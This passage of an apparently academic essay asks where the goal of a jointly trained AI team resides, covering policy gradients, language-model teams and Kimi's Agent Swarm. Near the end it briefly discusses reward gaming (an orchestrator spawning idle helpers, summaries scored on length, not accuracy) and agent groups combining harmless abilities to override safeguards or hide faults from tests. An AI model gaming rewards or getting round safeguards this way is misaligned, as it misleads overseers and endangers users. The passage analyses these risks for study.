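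Flint's argument counts against placing the robots' goal in one member, but it does not quite show that the goal has no location, because the goal could still be in the team. He says that a robot moving a vase divides clearly into an engine (the robot) and an object (the vase). Two robots moving a box divide in the same way, with the team as the engine. If neither robot could move the box alone, there may be no answer to which of the two is the engine.

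His notion of retargetability supports the same conclusion. A small change to a robot's memory can give it a different destination for the vase, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells. The frozen two-action pair is more like the tree, because changing one policy from "play 1" to "play 0" produces a mismatch. To make the team pursue the other matching pair of actions, someone has to change both policies.

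Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. They don't think retargetability solves this, because changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. We could redirect the box by editing the robots' policies, but also by moving the mark or building a wall. Flint could reply that he never promised to identify an agent. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to change if the team pursues the wrong target. For that, it helps to know which parts would respond to a change elsewhere, which the retraining test checks.

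### What could guide a team without its critic

In *An externalist teleology* (2021), Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea also look beyond the goal-directed thing itself. They argue that goal-directed things get their direction from a larger structure around them, which they call a field. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound of its target ship. Its internal parts turn it, but only the sound carries information about where the ship is. The sound therefore explains why the torpedo returns to its course after a current drags it away and why it can find the ship from many starting points, both typical features of goal-directed behavior. Babcock and McShea contrast the torpedo with self-driving cars that have no maps or GPS, only a list of every turn in advance. Such cars would resemble the StarCraft policies that received only their identity and the time step.

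During training, the critic similarly corrects the policies wherever they wander. Fields in this theory normally surround what they guide physically, which the critic does not do, but *Machine wanting* (2013) allows that the containment could in principle be virtual in an artificial system. Discarding the critic removes this guidance and, in a sense, the need for it, because frozen policies no longer wander.

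When the team acts, something has to guide its members' actions, and the obvious source is the task itself. The robots could steer by the mark on the floor, and a StarCraft unit by the positions of its enemies. In Dec-Tiger, the tiger's sound guides the agents, though each hears it imperfectly. The frozen two-action pair has no such guide, because neither agent observes anything.

The team might also guide its own members. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) says that one structure can be both a field for the parts inside it and a mechanism within something larger. A single teammate would not be a field for another, because the paper does not count influence between things of similar size as direction by a field. But if each unit adjusts to the formation as a whole, the formation could be a field that keeps the units in place.

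However, none of these fields seems to contain the team's goal. A torpedo that fled from ships could use the same sound as one that hunts them. Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism that moves toward light at one stage of its development and away from it at another because a gene switches. They argue that the gene is a second goal-directed system with its own field, and that natural selection ultimately shaped such fields. For a trained team, the counterpart of natural selection is the training process. In *Elusive but everywhere*, McShea and Babcock say that selection explains where goal-seeking systems come from, but not how they find their goals from moment to moment.

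For the robots, the explanation has three parts. Training explains why they push the box toward the mark rather than away from it. The mark's position explains which way they push at a given moment. The policies turn what the robots sense into movement. We need all three to explain why the box arrives, and the goal does not reside in any one of them.

The theory is very permissive, though. McShea and Babcock accept that a falling rock is goal-directed to a minimal degree, because gravity guides it. So we learn little from finding a field around a team until we know how wide a range of disturbances the team can recover from.

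### One network or several learners

The discussion so far has assumed that we know how many agents there are. The mathematics of training makes this less obvious. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014; first presented in 2000), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, compared a central learner that adjusts a whole team's parameters with separate learners that each adjust their own. Because the joint policy is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

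log π(a | h) = log π₁(a₁ | h₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Agent i's parameters θᵢ appear in only one of these terms. If R is the return and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ, then

R ∇ᵢ log π(a | h) = R ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The left side is the central learner's update for θᵢ, and the right side is the update agent i would compute alone from its own history and action and the shared reward. The two updates are identical after every episode, not just on average, as long as all the agents learn at the same time from the same experience. In the two-action game, the updates are the same whether one program holds both agents' parameters or two programs each hold one agent's parameters.

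The same derivation works inside a single network. Thomas and Barto introduced coagent networks in 2011. These are networks of units whose outputs are partly random, and each unit is itself a reinforcement learner that treats the other units as part of its environment. If unit i receives the input xᵢ and gives the output uᵢ, the probability of everything the network does in one step is again a product:

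π₁(u₁ | x₁) × π₂(u₂ | x₂) × … × πₘ(uₘ | xₘ)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating leaves one term per unit, as before. In *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019) prove that, for tasks with many steps, if every unit follows its own local gradient, the whole network follows the gradient of its expected return. They extend the result to units that act at different times.

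One of their examples is the option-critic, a well-known design for a single agent that learns skills. They show that it is equivalent to three coagents: one that picks a skill, one that carries it out and one that decides when to stop. The same system can therefore be described as a single agent or as a team of three.

Most deep networks do not learn this way. Their units are usually deterministic, and training sends each weight a correction calculated from the rest of the network, so it is less natural to call a unit a learner. The equivalence still shows that a shared reward and a common gradient do not distinguish a team from a single agent. Kostas and colleagues mention two other differences. Members of a team usually have separate presences in the environment, and their objectives may conflict. Only the first applies to a team with one reward.

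We can draw opposite conclusions from this equivalence. If a team's goal has no single location because it depends on many parts, then neither does a single network's goal. But someone who is confident that a single network can have a goal could argue, by the same reasoning, that a team can have one too. The equivalence makes it hard to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't show which conclusion is right.

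### What communication changes

Units in a network pass signals to each other while they act, but the members of a decentralized team often cannot. This difference does not affect the derivation, because xᵢ may include the outputs of other units. Each unit's update is its part of the whole network's gradient, with or without communication.

Communication changes what the parts can achieve together. Peshkin and colleagues imagine a diner who should have vodka with pickles 10 percent of the time and milk with cereal the rest. If separate policies choose the drink and the food independently at these frequencies, they mismatch them in 18 percent of meals. If the food policy can observe the chosen drink, it can always choose the matching food.

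The same change lets the two-action team escape a poor start. Suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's action before choosing. Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays 1, and let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that agent 2 plays 1 after seeing a 0 and a 1. The expected reward is

2pq₁ + (1 − p)(1 − q₀)

Raising q₁ and lowering q₀ always help, so agent 2 learns to match whatever it sees. If all three probabilities start at 0.2, p first falls to about 0.11, because agent 2 still rarely matches a 1. Once agent 2 matches often enough, p rises again, and both agents end up choosing 1. Without communication, they both ended up choosing 0 from the same start.

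Communication would also make the Dec-Tiger team more rational as a whole. If the two agents pooled their four signals and settled ties with one shared coin toss, they would always open the same door, and their expected return would rise from about −16.2 to about 11.7.

Communication is therefore a real difference between a tightly connected network and a team of isolated members, but it is a difference of degree. A few bits per step may be enough in one task and far too few in another. Communication also can't give the team information that no member has. If someone swaps the payoffs after training, two frozen agents that have learned always to play 1 will keep playing it even if they can talk, and so will a single frozen network that chooses both actions. The main reason to doubt that the frozen pair has a goal therefore doesn't depend on there being two agents.

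## Teams of language models trained together

A frozen pair that always plays 1 cannot respond to a payoff swap, but two frozen language models might, because someone could describe the new payoffs in their prompts. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has learned from a vast amount of text before it joins any team. The Dec-POMDP still describes a team of language models. As Amato explains, an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is its complete response, and the horizon is the limit on the number of turns. Each agent keeps its dialog history private, and all of them share one reward.

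### Training without a critic

Centralized critics and mixing networks scale poorly when an action can be any text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained teams without either. Their method, multi-agent group relative policy optimization (MAGRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. The trainer samples G joint responses, scores each with the team reward, and calculates an advantage for each joint response g:

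A⁽ᵍ⁾ = R⁽ᵍ⁾ − (1/G) Σ R⁽ᵏ⁾

R is the sum of rewards from that turn onward. The trainer moves agent i's parameters in the direction A⁽ᵍ⁾ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ⁽ᵍ⁾ | hᵢ), averaged over the group. If a joint response had a higher return than the group's average, the update makes each agent's part in it more likely. Amato identifies this as the policy gradient of Peshkin and colleagues with a group average as its baseline. The method has no critic to discard after training, so the team's goal could not have resided in one.

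In the two-action game, suppose a group of four rounds contains each joint action once. The average reward is 0.75, so the advantage is 1.25 when both agents play 1, 0.25 when both play 0, and −0.75 when their actions differ. When agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1, the trainer makes both actions less likely, although the team would have received a reward of 2 if agent 1 had played 1.

Sharing one advantage also lets a member that contributes nothing receive full credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that MAGRPO does not directly address this free-riding. One alternative it covers uses Shapley values, which credit each agent with its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which agents could join the team. Amato describes another approach, LLM-MCA, in which a frozen language model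 reads the record of an episode and assigns each agent a numerical credit. Like a centralized critic, this model is not used at execution.

Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on writing and programming. In the programming task, one 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. On problems chosen because they divide naturally, the pair passed 40.1 percent of the tests before training and 71.2 percent after. A single 7-billion-parameter model passed 63.4 percent before training and 66.7 percent after. On HumanEval, a standard set that includes problems that can't be sensibly divided, the pair improved from 42.5 to 61.6 percent but stayed below the single untrained model's 64.8 percent.

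### Training with a centralized critic

Group averages require many responses when a task takes several turns. If the trainer samples K joint responses at every turn and continues from each of them, n agents must generate nK(Kᴴ − 1)/(K − 1) responses for an episode of H turns. For two agents and four turns, that is 60 responses when K is 2 and 680 when K is 4.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, replaced the group average with a critic that is itself a language model. In their method, CoLLM-CC, the critic takes in every agent's dialog history, along with the turn number and the team's progress on the task. After each turn the trainer computes

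δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

and moves each agent's parameters in the direction δ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), apart from a correction for responses sampled from an older version of the policy. A positive δ means that the turn went better than the critic had estimated. A variant called CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own critic, which takes in only that agent's history. This is the nearest thing in the study to training the members separately, although they still learn at the same time and from the shared reward.

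The table gives scores in percent, averaged over five runs. In the two Minecraft tasks, a pair of agents builds lettering or a house, and the score measures how much the result overlaps with the specification.

| Task | Untrained pair | MAGRPO | One critic per agent | Centralized critic | One larger model, trained with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing posts | 22.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
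| Writing introductions | 49.0 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Programming | 50.0 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 62.5 |
| Minecraft lettering | 5.9 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 | 49.8 |
| Minecraft house | 46.1 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

For the short writing tasks, the choice of method made little difference. In programming, a single wrong token can break the whole program, so the reward can drop abruptly. Teams with one critic per agent became unstable late in training on these tasks. In Minecraft, training with one critic per agent failed to converge, which Liu and colleagues attribute to each agent's partners changing their policies.

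The comparison with MAGRPO is less clear. In programming, MAGRPO almost matched the centralized critic but needed about 5,000 training steps to stabilize, compared with 2,000 for the critic. In Minecraft, the researchers cut MAGRPO's group size from 4 to 2 to limit computation, which probably explains part of why it did worse there.

It is also unclear whether the critic's advantage would hold in much larger models, since the agents in these experiments had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) calls a centralized critic resource-intensive and unstable at the scale of language models and uses group averages instead. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that it is also hard for the critic to work out the state of the task, and what each agent knows, from long stretches of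 text.

### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, avoids the credit problem by training only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator divides a task among helper agents that it creates. Training updates only the orchestrator. The helpers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the trainer treats their reports as observations that the orchestrator receives. The Kimi team chose this design because the correctness of the final answer does not show how well each helper did.

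The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the team's final result. An orchestrator trained only on r_perf may learn to do all the work itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating helpers. It could exploit this by creating many helpers with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks the helpers complete. The trainer gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only r_perf.

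A temporary bonus of this kind would also work in the two-action game. If both agents start with a 0.2 probability of playing 1, an extra 0.5 for playing 1 would raise each agent's slope from −0.4 to +0.1. Once both probabilities had passed one third, the trainer could remove the bonus and the agents would still converge on both playing 1.

The Kimi team also limits the orchestrator's time. Of the helpers in each parallel group, only the slowest counts toward the limit. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three helpers take 10, 12 and 30, the count is 31 steps rather than the total of 53. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps would reduce the count to 16, while adding a helper with a trivial job would leave it unchanged.

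On broad searches, Agent Swarm achieved an F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, of 79.0 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. There was no comparison with an untrained orchestrator, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from training. Moonshot has kept the method, and its newer K3 Swarm can direct up to 300 helpers, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*.

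Agent Swarm's orchestrator keeps directing the helpers after training, so the system is not CTDE in the usual sense. This matters for locating the goal because a centralized critic is gone after training, while the orchestrator still chooses what the team does. If someone changed the task reward and retrained the system, only the orchestrator's parameters would change. Under the retraining test, the response to the team reward would therefore lie entirely in the orchestrator's training, even though the helpers may do most of the work.

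Such teams also have a less definite membership. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm partly by the orchestrator creating its helpers at run time, with different roles, tools and sometimes underlying models. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), the software that runs the team changes an agent's instructions and tools at each assignment, so the same agent can browse the web for one task and then review another agent's work.

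### Dispositions from earlier training

A small policy usually starts from random parameters, but a language model already has tendencies when team training begins. In the 2025 study, pairs not yet trained together scored 71.5 percent for structure when writing two sections of an introduction and only 25.9 percent when writing a short and a long summary. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to copies of the same model tending to write responses of similar length, which suited the reward for the introduction but not the one for the summaries.

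Training on the team reward may or may not remove these habits. MAGRPO does not limit how far training moves the models from their initial state. *DecArena* (2026), which trains larger decentralized teams with a similar method, adds a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

The two-action game shows what such a penalty can preserve. Suppose two 1s cost the team 1, two 0s pay 2 and a mismatch pays nothing. Without a penalty, training leads both agents to play 0 from any start. With a penalty of β times the divergence from the starting policy, where θ₀ is an agent's starting parameter, training stops when

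θ = θ₀ + (q − 2) / β

and the same holds for agent 2 with p in place of q. With β = 1, agents that started at 0.5 end up playing 1 about 13 percent of the time, while agents that started at 0.8 still do so about 46 percent of the time. The team reward cannot explain that difference, since it was the same for both pairs. Someone who looked for the goal in the training process would have to include the training each member received before it joined the team.

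### Messages and adaptation during execution

Language models can also learn together to collaborate through discussion. In MAPoRL, a training method from Park, Han and colleagues (2025), several models first answer independently and then discuss their answers.

Agents that talk to each other can still fail to coordinate. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 programming experiments, untrained pairs passed 50.0 percent of the time when they worked in parallel, but only 25.0 percent after a round of discussion. They passed 62.5 percent of the time when the second agent could read the first one's finished code. In discussion, each agent adapts to what the other wrote last, so the two revisions may no longer fit together. Similarly, if the agents in the two-action game choose different actions and each then copies the other's, they swap actions and still don't match.

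The third difference is adaptation in context. Some small policies with memory can adapt while their weights are frozen, but a language model can adapt to anything written in its prompt. In the 2025 programming experiments, some teams could revise their code after receiving error reports on their first attempt. They passed 75.0 percent of the tests on the divisible problems, compared with 71.2 percent for teams trained to answer once. The gain is small and combines the effects of feedback and different training.

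The payoff swap is a more useful test when models can adapt in context. A tester can freeze the weights, describe the new payoffs to both agents and see whether their behavior changes. If it does, the agents are responding to the objective during execution. That response might still come from each model's general tendency to follow instructions rather than from their joint training, so the tester should compare them with a pair that wasn't trained together.

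### Tests for organization in a group

Information theory can help us look for organization in a group without first proposing a goal. Mutual information measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. Synergy is the information that several members' actions carry together but none carries alone. If a group's future depends on its members' past actions in combination, the group has some structure that describing each member separately would leave out.

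Christoph Riedl applied such measures to groups of language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). The models played a guessing game without communicating and with only minimal feedback on the group's result. Riedl varied the prompts at random. With plain prompts, the groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between members. Giving each model a persona produced stable differences between them. When the prompts also told the models to think about what the others might do, their contributions became complementary. Nobody had trained these models as a team, so prompts alone can change how a group is organized.

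The two-action game shows why such results need careful interpretation. If both agents toss fair coins, neither action alone predicts whether they will match, but the two together determine it, so there is one bit of synergy even though the agents are not coordinating. The trained pair that always plays 1 coordinates perfectly, yet every information measure is zero because nothing varies. With the colored light, if each color is equally likely, each agent's action gives one bit of information about the other's, but only because both depend on the light. These measures detect dependence between the members' actions, but a researcher needs further evidence to connect it to a goal.

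### Emergent goals and emergent capabilities

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "emergent agency" among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems dangerous. Emergent agency means that new goals or capabilities can arise when people combine systems that are innocuous on their own. They distinguish emergent capabilities, which the group has but its members lack alone, from emergent goals, which the group pursues but which cannot be ascribed to any individual member.

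A group of agents can have a new ability without having a new goal, or the reverse. If one agent can find a flaw in a program and another can write code to exploit it, together they can carry out an attack, but that does not mean they are trying to. A group might also persistently steer toward a result that none of its members was aiming at, without being able to do anything its members can't do alone.

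The evidence for emergent capabilities is stronger. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work from 2024 on how individually harmless abilities might combine to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. The trained programming teams are a milder example, since pairs of small models passed more tests than a single larger model on divisible problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and discusses large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, but this is also a claim about capabilities.

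The case for emergent goals rests mostly on argument. Hammond and colleagues write that groups "could" develop them, and list theories of emergent goals as a direction for future research. The programming teams did develop ways of dividing the work that nobody had specified, but these were ways of earning a reward the researchers had chosen. In some cases, the helper's function handled the core logic and the main function added a backup. In others, the main agent acted as a coordinator and left subtasks to the helper.

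A bad collective result also does not show that the group was aiming at it. Jørgensen and colleagues mention agents that exhaust a shared resource because each responds sensibly to competition. To show that exhaustion was the group's goal, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by replenishing the resource or changing the incentives, and find that assuming this goal still predicted what the agents did.

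### What to audit and what to test

If the goal lies in the training process, the reward and the record of the training run are the natural places to look for it. Examining them can reveal problems without anyone running the team. The writing reward in the 2025 study combined the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. On summaries, MAGRPO raised the total from 23.2 to 94.5 percent, largely by raising the structure score, which depends on length, from 25.9 to 98.7. Liu and colleagues call these measures simple approximations. The reward does not depend on whether a summary is true, so an auditor who read the formula would know not to take the score as evidence of accuracy.

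However, much about a trained team cannot be inferred from its reward formula. The same programming reward led to several divisions of labor, some more prone to errors than others. An auditor who saw only the final reward for Kimi's orchestrator would miss the bonuses that had encouraged it to delegate, whose weights had by then fallen to zero. Habits that members bring from earlier training may not appear in the record of the team's run at all.

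If the goal lies in the joint behavior, the assembled team should be tested. Of the three approaches, only this one directly measures whether the parts fit together. It would catch a main function that was written on a wrong assumption about what the helper function does, an error that might not be visible when each agent's code is read separately.

A team can also pass its tests because one member compensates for another's errors. Suppose the helper's function is wrong for some inputs, but the main function's backup happens to handle them. The program passes every test, and the fault stays hidden until someone pairs the helper with a different main agent. Swarms are also hard to test thoroughly, since an orchestrator that creates its helpers at run time may assemble a different team for every task. A test of the whole system provides little evidence about combinations that did not come up.

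If the team's goal does not reside in any one part, testers can replace one part at a time and see which behavior persists. A new partner may reveal which helper is faulty, or show that an agent depends on conventions from its own training run. The Kimi team makes one such substitution during training by pairing the orchestrator with small helpers first and larger ones later.

Substituting partners can miss the cases that worry Hammond and colleagues. Suppose two 1s were a dangerous outcome in the two-action game. Two agents that always play 1 would produce it every time, but pairing each with a safe partner that always plays 0 would never reveal it. With language models, a new partner also writes different messages, so a change in an agent's behavior may be a response to the wording rather than to what the partner does. Because these agents adapt in context, one that fails in its first exchange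 with a new partner may succeed by the fifth. A short test would then make the agent look more dependent on its old team than it is.
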